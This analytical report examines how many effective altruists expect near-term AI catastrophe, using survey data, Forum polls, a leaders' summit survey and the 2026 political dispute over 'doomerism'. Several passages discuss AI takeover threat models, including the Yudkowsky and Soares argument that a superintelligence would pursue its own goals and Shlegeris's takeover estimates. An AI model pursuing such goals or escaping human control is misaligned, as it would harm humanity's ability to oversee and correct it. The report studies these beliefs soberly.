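# Belief in near-term AI catastrophe within effective altruism: how common it is, how self-selection affects it, and what it changes

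## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible. It goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the founding idea as treating charity like a maths problem, by working out which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. The movement's main causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. During the 2010s it spread through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and it soon gained influence in Silicon Valley. The fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency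 exchange FTX and for a time EA's best-known champion, damaged its reputation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

Members put a good deal of effort into cause prioritisation, which means deciding which problems should get the most money and work. They favour problems that are large, that few others are working on, and that money can help solve. Their choices have varied widely. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists bednets and vitamin A for children in poor countries, bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides, lead-free paint, campaigns to build more housing, and sewage testing to catch new diseases early. Olvera cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that the movement has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children. Pandemic preparedness and AI fall under another heading, catastrophic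 risks.

AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, overlaps with EA and got much of its early money from it. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest funder associated with EA, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Interest in AI is strongest among longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future matter most, or nearly most, in deciding what to do. Many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forlini says they did so because they expect AI to be capable of both great good and great harm.

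Olvera reports that many newcomers to AI safety join because they care about AI, not because of EA, and that AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes. Some effective altruists work on malaria and rarely think about AI, some AI safety researchers have no tie to EA, and some people belong to both groups, so a head count in one group is weak evidence about the other.

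### AGI, timelines and p(doom)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most human work as well as people. Forecasts depend on which work counts, so someone who includes plumbing and nursing will name a later year than someone who includes only desk work. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually the year by which they give it a 50% chance. People with short timelines give AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving within about five years. A person whose timeline is 2045 may still give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031.

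An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a world where people live comfortably under machines they can never again overrule. Some forecasters ask only about extinction, and a person should give a lower probability for that than for existential catastrophe.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, by a stated date if one is given. Two people can quote the same number and mean different things by it. One may have this century in mind and the other all of time. One may be assuming that somebody builds AGI, while the other allows for the chance that nobody does. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems, the parts fit together like this:

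chance of catastrophe = chance that AGI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

A person can therefore have a low p(doom) because they doubt that AGI is coming or because they expect it to turn out well, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

### Four beliefs that pass for one

Someone who calls EA a movement that expects AI to destroy humanity soon might have any of these in mind:

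- AI risk deserves high priority. This is a judgement about where money and work should go.
- AGI is probably near. This is a forecast about technology, and a person can make it cheerfully.
- AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% believes this.
- AGI is near and catastrophe is likely. Call this short-timeline doom: the joint belief that AGI is likely within about five years and that it will more likely than not cause an existential catastrophe.

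Only short-timeline doom counts as belief in near-term AI catastrophe. Anyone who holds it must also think that AGI is near and that AI could cause a catastrophe. But someone can believe both of those things, and also make AI their top priority, while still expecting things to go fine.

Ingrid and Tomás are invented colleagues at an AI safety organisation. Ingrid thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years and that, if it does, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% chance that both happen. Tomás puts the same two probabilities at 70% and 60%, which gives 42%.

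A 3% chance of catastrophe is enough to put AI at the top of Ingrid's list. If the catastrophe is extinction, that chance means 240 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today. A programme that cut the risk from 3% to 2.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, more than double Olvera's figure for the movement's work so far. This calculation counts only people now living, so Ingrid doesn't need longtermism to reach her conclusion. A longtermist who adds future generations gets a far larger number.

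The sum relies on an estimate that no trial can check. Researchers can test whether bednets save children, but not whether a programme cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the real cut was a thousandth of that, bednets may well do more good. Plenty of people could therefore share Ingrid's 3% and still give to malaria charities, and the priority people give to the risk doesn't show how large it is.

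Ingrid and Tomás would both say that AI should be EA's top cause, but a surveyor who read that answer as a belief in doom would be right only about Tomás. A single p(doom) figure also misclassifies people, because the definition sets one threshold for AGI's arrival and another for what follows. Someone who only just clears both has an overall figure of little more than 25%, which is why Tomás can hold short-timeline doom with a figure below half. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% who expects AGI in 2060 does not hold short-timeline doom.

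To count the people who expect near-term AI catastrophe, researchers need to know both when each person expects AGI and how likely that person thinks it is to end in catastrophe. Suppose 40% of a group have short timelines and 20% think AGI would more likely than not end in catastrophe. The share who hold both views could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

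### The dispute of September and October 2026

In September 2026 the description of EA as a doom movement entered American politics. By then, worry about AI extended well beyond EA. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reports that staff at AI companies, US lawmakers and the European Union all called for limits in the week before 11 September. On 14 September President Trump replied on his social network that he was the "Hoax Buster" and that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was another hoax (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient safeguard.

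Trump's officials blamed effective altruism. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, said organisations with EA links were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. On 16 September an account linked to the department followed up with a picture of Trump raising his fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later Trump's allies attacked Dario Amodei, chief executive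 of Anthropic, as the face of "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Amodei is a poor representative of EA because, although many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement, Scribner notes that he has never identified as an effective altruist.

Scribner and Forlini both describe the motive as fear of losing ground to China. Forlini adds worry about the stock market, which AI shares have lifted, and suggests that attacking EA is a way to discredit a broader public anxiety before it leads to legislation.

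The accusation varies by speaker. Trump's "hoax" is about whether the danger is real, while Michael objects to an ideology and Sacks to a lobby. In the remarks Scribner reports, none of them says how many effective altruists expect catastrophe. None needs to, since the number of believers doesn't determine whether the danger is real. The reporters explaining the dispute also attributed different beliefs to EA. Scribner wrote that many supporters take seriously the risk that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, which describes Ingrid. Forlini wrote that adherents believe AI carries a high risk of ending humanity, which is much closer to Tomás's view.

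Effective altruists continued to face accusations from opposite sides through the autumn. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a Stanford student paper, Wang (2026) alleged that they had made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Three weeks later, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accused the movement of being too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Both could be right about different people in EA, but it is hard to see how both could be right about the movement as a whole.

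### Olvera's reply

Olvera's essay of 8 October is the most direct answer to the charge from someone inside the movement. Olvera discovered EA through a book and, months later, booked a flight from a diplomatic posting in West Africa to the movement's 2017 conference. Olvera argues that the public is judging EA by "its loudest minority", and makes several claims that are best considered separately.

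Olvera writes that one wing of AI safety, which does not speak for most of the field, thinks AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity. Some people in this wing truly believe this, but "after many conversations", Olvera has come to think that more of them see a real but smaller chance and convey certainty to spur action. According to Olvera, many others in the field, and effective altruists outside it, see such displays of certainty as neither honest nor well founded.

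Olvera claims that people in this wing who exaggerate the chance of extinction outnumber those who mean what they say. If that is right, even a careful count of public statements would overestimate the number of believers. The claim also makes it odd to define the wing as people who put that chance above 50%, as Olvera does, since most of them probably don't.

Unlike short-timeline doom, Olvera's threshold covers only extinction and sets no date. It leaves out people who expect humanity to survive without control of its future, but it can include people who expect extinction later than short-timeline doom allows. Olvera's group could therefore be larger or smaller than the group with short-timeline doom.

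Olvera's title is about EA, but the passage on "doomers" is about AI safety, so it is unclear which group they are a minority of. If a fifth of AI safety people held the view and a tenth of effective altruists worked in AI safety, the believers working in AI safety would make up 2% of EA. Olvera gives no actual proportions. The evidence is personal acquaintance: "most people I know" in AI safety work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and people in Olvera's circles answer questions about doom with nuanced points about power grids or bioweapons. This is honest testimony and has some value as evidence, particularly about how people talk in private. But people tend to know others who think as they do, and someone from the most pessimistic part of the field could say just as sincerely that everyone they know expects the worst, so Olvera's claim still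 needs to be tested with surveys.

### MacAskill against Yudkowsky and Soares

Olvera points to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the wing's position. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest AI safety organisation. In April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Alignment means getting an AI's goals to match what people want.

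The book argues that if anyone uses anything like present techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it will pursue some goal of its own and remake the world in ways that leave no room for humans, even if it bears them no malice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the book, stresses in his round-up *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when this would happen. A reader could accept their whole argument and still not believe that catastrophe is near, either because they expect superintelligence to be decades away or because they expect governments to stop it.

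MacAskill, who co-founded EA, gave the book a negative review, though he credited Yudkowsky and Soares with saying plainly what they believe. They rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception, so training an AI towards one goal may leave it pursuing another. MacAskill replies that nobody was steering evolution towards a particular motive, whereas developers can test a system in many settings, correct it as they go and look, at least partly, inside it. He also thinks the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, because if progress is gradual, people can use each generation of AI to help align the next. He considers a global halt very unlikely to happen, possibly harmful, and a distraction from more modest measures.

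Mowshowitz rejects nearly all of this. He thinks the book answers the point about evolution and that its argument does not rely on a leap, though its illustrative story contains a very mild one. The underlying disagreement, which nobody has settled, is about how much people can learn from weaker systems before they face one that could overpower them, and whether what they learn will be enough.

MacAskill has nonetheless put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, and wants work on many fronts to reduce it. He is a real example of Ingrid's position. Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, also criticised the book, writing that "the evidence for imminent existential risk is far from airtight".

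Other senior figures are gloomier. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He gave roughly even odds of things going well if humanity stays reckless. "Not going well" covers more than extinction, and perhaps more than existential catastrophe, so Karnofsky's figure and MacAskill's do not measure the same thing. Still, the gap between them is hard to explain by wording alone, and it makes an official EA view difficult to identify. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes most AI safety people, including Alexander, as "uncertain and confused", and contrasts them with MIRI, which offers what it calls moral clarity.

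A person's p(doom) does not determine their views on AI policy either. Mowshowitz, answering a blogger who put the risk at 10% to 20%, wrote that at those odds he would favour delaying superintelligence for a while if there were a way to do so. Many people who think survival is likely could sign a call for a slowdown. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, common in September 2026, that everyone who wanted limits on AI was a doomer.

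### The questions to answer

Anyone judging the description has to work through these, preferably in this order:

1. How many effective altruists hold short-timeline doom, as opposed to giving AI high priority or thinking a catastrophe possible?
2. Do the movement's leaders, whom researchers surveyed in 2026, and AI safety specialists hold it more often than ordinary members?
3. How much of the result comes from self-selection, the process by which people who already lean towards a view are likelier to join, stay in, rise in or answer for a group, and how much from persuasion after they join?
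4. Do forecasters and AI researchers outside EA give very different odds when they answer the same question?
5. How well have earlier forecasts by people in and around the movement turned out?
6. What have organisations done differently because of the belief, and how much of the money for AI work would funders have given anyway at Ingrid's 3%?

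## Reading surveys of the whole community

The EA Survey is the main source of numbers on what effective altruists think. It dates back to 2014, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, now runs it. The survey is a poor guide to whether respondents expect a catastrophe, though it does show well what they want the movement to fund.

### Who answers the EA Survey

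EA has no membership list, so nobody can draw a random sample of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities instead posts an open link on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and invites anyone who identifies with EA, "however loosely", to answer. Organisers of local groups pass the link on. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) includes a separate link for sharing, so that Rethink Priorities can track where respondents came from. The main questions take about ten minutes, and one respondent wins $1,000 to donate to charity.

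The 2024 wave opened on 9 December, according to *effective altruism survey*, the Forum's index of survey posts. In total, 2,078 people took part. Their median age was 31, 69% were men and 70% placed themselves left of centre.

Tracking links show which website or group a respondent came from, but not who ignored the invitation or never saw it. Someone who gives to malaria charities every December but has never opened the Forum would probably not hear about the survey. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that no one knows the true make-up of the community, and it suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take part.

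Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to "top priority", with "near-top priority" second-highest. In 2024 they also had to trade causes off by dividing EA's resources, in percentages, among longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), near-term causes that help humans, near-term causes that help animals, and everything else.

### AI's rise to joint first place

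About 1,850 people rated the causes in the 2024 wave, and Rethink Priorities published the results in 2025. Of these, 35% called AI risks a top priority, while 30% said the same of global health and poverty, 21% of animal welfare, 15% of biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and 5% of mental health.

Those five figures already add up to more than 100%, because people could give the top rating to as many causes as they liked. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes AI risks as slightly more likely to be "the single top cause". This is a little misleading, since a respondent could rate AI and malaria joint first.

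About 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% rated global health that highly. At least about 40% must therefore have given both causes that rating. This fits badly with the idea that EA is split into two camps, one worried about AI and the other about poverty.

AI is now rated level with global health, but in 2015 global health and poverty had a clear lead. Ratings of most causes rose until about 2020 and then diverged. Climate change and mental health fell to their lowest recorded averages in 2024. Ratings of AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since these causes first appeared in the survey, and they are the only two that have risen since 2022.

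A change in who answered the surveys could explain part of the rise in AI's average rating. Highly engaged people, meaning those who put their own involvement in the top two of five levels, made up 44% of the sample in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. They rate AI more highly than other respondents do, so their growing share would raise its average even if nobody's opinion changed. This can't explain all of the rise, because between 2019 and 2022 AI's rating rose both among the highly engaged and among everyone else.

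Each wave of the survey consists largely of different people. Of the 2022 respondents who described themselves as left or centre-left, the two largest political groups, Rethink Priorities could match only about a quarter to an answer in 2024. Some had probably left EA, while others may have skipped the survey or used a new email address. The number of people rating causes also fell, from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024. There was no full wave in 2025, so these ratings are now roughly two years old, which is a long time in discussions of AI.

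### How much engagement changes the answer

Ballan calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of which causes people favour. On average, highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help humans. The averages for other respondents were 29.7% and 45.8%. Age, gender and student status made little difference by comparison.

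This matters because highly engaged people probably make up far more of the sample than of the community. Their share of the sample follows from the published averages. All respondents together gave longtermist causes 35.0%. If h is the highly engaged share, then

38.9h + 29.7(1 − h) = 35.0

which makes h about 0.58. The same sum for near-term human causes, where the overall average was 36.6%, gives 0.57. So somewhat over half the respondents were highly engaged, much as in 2022.

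Nobody knows the true share in the community. Suppose it is 20%. The longtermist share of resources would then be

0.2 × 38.9 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 31.5%

That is three and a half points below the published figure, because the two groups are only nine points apart. The correction changes the comparison between causes more. Near-term human causes lead longtermist ones by less than two points in the published averages and by 11 points after reweighting.

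The 2022 wave allows a similar exercise with people instead of shares of a budget. Rethink Priorities counted how many respondents gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause and not to a near-term human one, and how many did the opposite. (Others gave it to both, or only to something else, such as animal welfare.)

| | Highly engaged | Everyone else | As published | If 20% were highly engaged |
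|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for longtermist causes, 2024 | 38.9% | 29.7% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| Resources for near-term human causes, 2024 | 29.6% | 45.8% | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| People who put longtermist causes first, 2022 | 47% | 26% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| People who put near-term human causes first, 2022 | 13% | 31% | 21.0% | 27.4% |

In the 2022 EA Survey sample, people who put longtermist causes first outnumbered those who put near-term human causes first by almost two to one. If one in five people in the community were highly engaged, the two groups would be close to equal. Using the survey to claim that the whole movement has adopted longtermism therefore depends heavily on who responded.

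Reweighting changes the proportions of the two groups but not the answers within each, so it can never produce a longtermist share below the 29.7% that the less engaged respondents chose. Less engaged people who didn't respond may well differ from those who did, since anyone who spends ten minutes on a survey about EA has at least some interest in it. If 20% of the community is again assumed to be highly engaged, but only a quarter of the others resemble the less engaged respondents and the remaining three quarters would give longtermist causes just 20%, the overall share falls to about 26%. Those added figures are guesses, as any others would be, because the survey has no data on people who never took it.

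It is also somewhat unclear what "highly engaged" measures. People rate themselves, but the description of the highest level mentions helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities could be as committed as anyone and still choose a lower level. If so, the scale partly sorts people by the kind of work they do. *EA Survey 2020* found that self-rated engagement matched other signs of involvement, such as belonging to groups and taking part in activities, which is some reassurance. Rethink Priorities adds that respondents who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which is about donations rather than jobs, also leaned towards longtermist causes.

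"Longtermist causes" also covers more than AI. In a supplementary survey over the winter of 2023–24, about 600 people divided resources among narrower categories. On average, they gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.8% to farmed and wild animals together, 23.2% to AI risks and 16.0% to other existential risks. So about two fifths of the resources for existential risks went to dangers other than AI.

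### AE Studio's survey and the argument over it

The results of a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, seem to contradict those of the EA Survey. AE Studio posted its questionnaire on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a site where many AI safety researchers write, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. About 250 effective altruists answered. To be eligible, they had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Technical alignment researchers had a separate survey, which about 125 of them answered.

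The effective altruists rated global health, animal welfare, and work on choosing causes and giving effectively as the most promising areas. They rated AI risk lower, though most still thought it somewhat promising. About 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus, and about 25% agreed. About 30% said the movement's shift towards those causes had been positive, and about 35% said it had not.

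Respondents also predicted how the community as a whole would answer. They expected AI and existential risk to come top, with an average rating of 4.43 on a five-point scale, but their own ratings averaged 3.84. They also expected other members to be much keener on longtermism than the sample turned out to be.

AE Studio concluded that effective altruists had "lukewarm" views about longtermism, and Rethink Priorities objected in the comments. In Rethink Priorities' own larger samples, AI risk ranked roughly level with global poverty, and animal welfare ranked clearly behind both. Rethink Priorities argued that "lukewarm" hid a division between highly engaged members, who favour longtermist causes, and less engaged ones, who favour near-term causes. AE Studio replied that its respondents were nearly all working on a cause, whereas the EA Survey is open to anyone. Rethink Priorities answered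 that this difference should have made AE Studio's respondents more favourable to longtermism, not less. Its own data included more than 500 people who worked for EA organisations and about 800 who worked directly on a cause, and both groups put AI risk and biosecurity first.

They also disagreed about wording. A person can call every cause "promising", the word AE Studio used, without saying which should get the money. Rethink Priorities suggested that the word might suit young fields better than established ones, though it admitted this hardly explains the high score for global health. It also noted that someone can favour longtermist causes and still be neutral about the movement's shift towards them, perhaps because they think other members should decide for themselves.

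AE Studio countered that Rethink Priorities had itself recently found complaints about too much focus on AI. Rethink Priorities agreed that a significant minority of the community felt this way, but the complaints came from people dissatisfied with EA, and only 16% of them had raised the issue. AE Studio changed its headline to say that effective altruists are "not collectively aligned about longtermism". It also said it would give Rethink Priorities' ratings more weight than its own in practical decisions, because Rethink Priorities had the larger sample.

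Rethink Priorities has better evidence than AE Studio on which causes active members put first. AE Studio's design left out alignment researchers, the people most likely to rate AI highly, while Rethink Priorities' count of people working on a cause did not exclude them. Donation choices suggest that AE Studio's sample also leaned toward animal welfare. In a rough sorting of the charities picked by 164 of its effective altruists, 81 people chose a group that works on animals or meat alternatives, 56 chose global health and 22 chose catastrophic risks. That puts about half in the animal group, while the average EA Survey respondent wanted about a quarter of resources to go to animals.

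This weakens the finding about predictions as well. AE Studio conceded that its respondents' predictions about the community were fairly close to what Rethink Priorities had measured. The respondents may have judged the community's views correctly while holding unusual views themselves. AE Studio thinks it more likely that members infer each other's opinions from what large funders such as Open Philanthropy pay for. That could also be true, but the survey can't establish it without a representative sample.

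The alignment researchers made a similar mistake on a question closer to near-term catastrophe. Most of them did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. If that result is right, it gives some support to Olvera's complaint about a loud minority, because even specialists mistook short timelines for the normal view in their field. The result dates from 2024, however, and their timelines may have changed since.

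### What a priority rating leaves out

Two people who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is could both tick "top priority" in a survey. The rating combines how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how far money could help and how many others are already working on it, and readers can't recover these separate judgments from it.

Rethink Priorities' questions about ideas give some indication of the reasoning behind the ratings. In 2022, 66% of respondents said they were comfortable supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions", and people who agreed tended to rate AI more highly. Agreeing sounds like Ingrid's view, but the statement is about the chance that an intervention works. Tomás could agree just as easily if he thinks disaster is likely and his own work has little chance of preventing it.

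Longtermism also partly explains AI's rating, though perhaps less than it used to. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, 37% disagreed, and those who agreed rated AI more highly. But average agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating kept rising, so growing support for longtermism can't explain the rise. Shorter timelines, higher estimates of the danger, or more news about AI might explain it, but the surveys had no question about timelines or the level of danger, so we can't tell.

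The ratings do put a rough upper limit on how many respondents believed in short-timeline doom. Anyone who believed in it would almost certainly call AI a top priority, unless they had decided that nothing could be done. Since 35% of respondents gave AI that rating, not many more than 35% can have believed in short-timeline doom when they answered, and the true figure could be far lower.

Later releases from the same survey wave do not narrow down how common the belief is. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* lists the topics of the full series as demographics, how people get involved, cause prioritisation, community information and geography, with possible supplementary posts. None of the listed topics covers timelines or p(doom).

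### The Forum's polls on timelines and doom

In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, an informal poll from around the end of 2025, a Forum member asked other users by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now. Voters picked the year by which they thought this was as likely as not, on a scale of 21 positions from 2026 to "never". The median was 2035. About 15% chose 2030 or sooner, which counted as a short timeline then. The question covered only intellectual work, so the same people would probably give later dates for AI that can also do physical jobs.

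The pollster suspected that effective altruists who work on AI were more likely than other members to vote and had shorter timelines. If so, the median for all effective altruists would be later than 2035, and the median for those in AI safety would be earlier. For comparison, the pollster cited a 2023 survey of LessWrong users, which gave a median AGI date of 2030.

The format caused some confusion. The pollster voted for an even chance of the world getting "crazy" by 2029, but the Forum's software displayed the vote as "70% 2026". One reader did not know how to choose a median from a range of 275 years, though they put the chance of AGI by 2035 below one in 10,000. The gaps between the available years also made the result less precise, and the pollster thought a continuous scale would have given a median of about 2034.

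An earlier Forum poll shows how much answers depend on the definition of AGI. In 2025 users voted on whether AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. The poll used criteria from the forecasting site Metaculus, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. One voter put the chance at perhaps 40%, then admitted that they hadn't read the criteria and had something more demanding in mind. For AI that met the Metaculus criteria, the voter thought 50% was fair, "maybe even higher".

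The person who ran the timeline polls also ran some on doom, but very few people took part. Of the 21 who voted on what "doom" covers, about 80% did not count humanity losing control of its future, which means that many Forum users' p(doom) leaves out some existential catastrophes. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined in this poll as mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The median for loss of control was also 15%, from a similarly tiny group. Even the sum of the two, 30%, is well below 50%.

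In a companion poll on policy, which drew 39 votes, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted an immediate pause and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. In total, 60% favoured stopping in some form, four times the share who expected expert-level AI by 2030. The voters may not have been the same people, but the gap is what one would expect if many supporters of a pause do not think an AI catastrophe is near.

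If the timeline poll drew as many votes as the one on policy, 15% would be about six people. The pollster did not report each voter's timeline alongside that voter's p(doom), so the share of voters who expect doom on a short timeline could be anywhere from zero to 15%.

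## Reading surveys of leaders and AI safety specialists

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees about their timelines and the risk of catastrophe. They published totals for each question but not how each attendee answered both. The totals still limit how many attendees could have believed in short-timeline doom.

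The attendees lead one field, but EA also has leaders who work on poverty and farm animals. A broader group answered a survey in August 2023, before the Meta Coordination Forum. The 45 invitees included MacAskill and Robinson, and 41 replied. On average, they wanted 47% of EA's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. That is about twice the 23% that Rethink Priorities' respondents gave AI risks the following winter, though the two surveys used different categories. The forum survey covered resources, lessons from FTX's collapse and the movement's direction, but not when AGI would arrive or how likely it was to end badly. The answers therefore have the same limitation as the EA Survey's priority ratings.

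### Who answered at the Summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit, which is much smaller than the movement's main conferences. The organisers have not explained how they chose guests in 2026, but they did explain how they chose them in 2023. According to *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023), a committee of eight advisers picked some people for their work and for how helpful they might be to other attendees. About 25 others recommended less well-known people from their own networks. The organisers planned for about 160 attendees. Labenz and Thomson stressed that they were not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work on existential risk.

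In 2026, 59 attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers did not report how many people attended or refused, so the response rate is unknown. If the event was as large as in 2023, the 59 would be about 37% of attendees. The organisers acknowledged that relying on consent adds a second bias to the one from who attended. The direction of this second bias is hard to guess, since people with very high and very low estimates could both have reasons to withhold their answers.

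### What attendees expected

The organisers defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts once it is possible to build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer has bought them. This is a demanding test because many jobs are physical. One respondent mentioned construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers. Another would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

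Attendees named the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The median of the 59 answers was 2033, and the range was 2027 to 2045. Thirteen people (22%) named 2030 or earlier, and 73% named 2035 or earlier. Forty-eight people also answered an optional question about the year by which AGI had a 25% chance. Their median answer was 2030, so at least half of them thought AGI had at least a 25% chance of arriving by then.

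Their timelines were shorter than those of the Forum's voters, whose median was 2035. The Forum poll covered only intellectual tasks, which should have produced earlier dates than the Summit's definition, so the real gap is probably wider than two years.

Half of the Summit's dates fell between 2031 and 2036. In the discussion below the results, one commenter contrasted this narrow range with Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for superintelligence, which had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's range describes one person's uncertainty, while the Summit's describes how far people's middle estimates differ. The Summit's range therefore doesn't show how confident each person was, since fifty-nine people could all name 2033 and each be very unsure about it.

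The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common. Nine people (15%) said 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median.

In this group of 59, a quarter of the answers were 50% or higher, so at most 15 people answered above 50%, and at least nine did. Between 15% and 25% of attendees therefore thought that extinction or disempowerment was more likely than not. This fits Olvera's claim that people with such views are a minority, even among those who have chosen to work on existential risk. Olvera's threshold would include fewer of them because it covers only extinction.

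Respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future without humans as they exist today as disempowerment, so long as people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third excluded a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that keeps many of its values, even if AIs then make the decisions. Such a handover would still be an existential catastrophe, because humans would permanently lose control, so the third respondent's answer may be too low for this report's purposes.

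The question also covered every cause of catastrophe, not only AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. A reporter could truthfully attribute either 35% or 9% to Shlegeris, and readers would get very different ideas of what he expects depending on which outcome the reporter chose.

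### How many could hold short-timeline doom

Only 13 attendees gave AGI at least even odds by 2030, so at most 13 of the 59, or 22%, can have combined that view with even odds of catastrophe. The general rule is:

share holding both beliefs ≤ the smaller of the two separate shares

At least 15 people put the risk at 50% or more, so the timeline share is the smaller of the two. With a catastrophe threshold of 70%, only nine people qualify, and the ceiling drops to 15%.

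The number of people who held both views could be far below the maximum, because the 13 with short timelines and the 15 or so with high risk estimates, out of 59, might be entirely different people. The organisers published one clue about the overlap, a correlation of −0.25 between AGI dates and risk estimates. People who expected AGI sooner therefore tended to give higher risk estimates.

The correlation of −0.25 is weak, and means that differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared). Attendees' risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so someone whose AGI date was one standard deviation earlier than the group's average would, on average, give a risk estimate about six points higher. Even this difference may be due to chance, because in a random sample of 59 people the margin of error around −0.25 would run from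 roughly −0.48 to just above zero.

The correlation still allows a rough guess at the overlap. If timelines and risk estimates were unrelated, about three of the 13 people with short timelines, or a quarter, would also put the risk at 50% or more. If the answers followed a bell curve with the published correlation, it would be about five people, or 8% of the whole group. The real answers were lopsided, so the actual number in the organisers' raw data could easily be two or eight.

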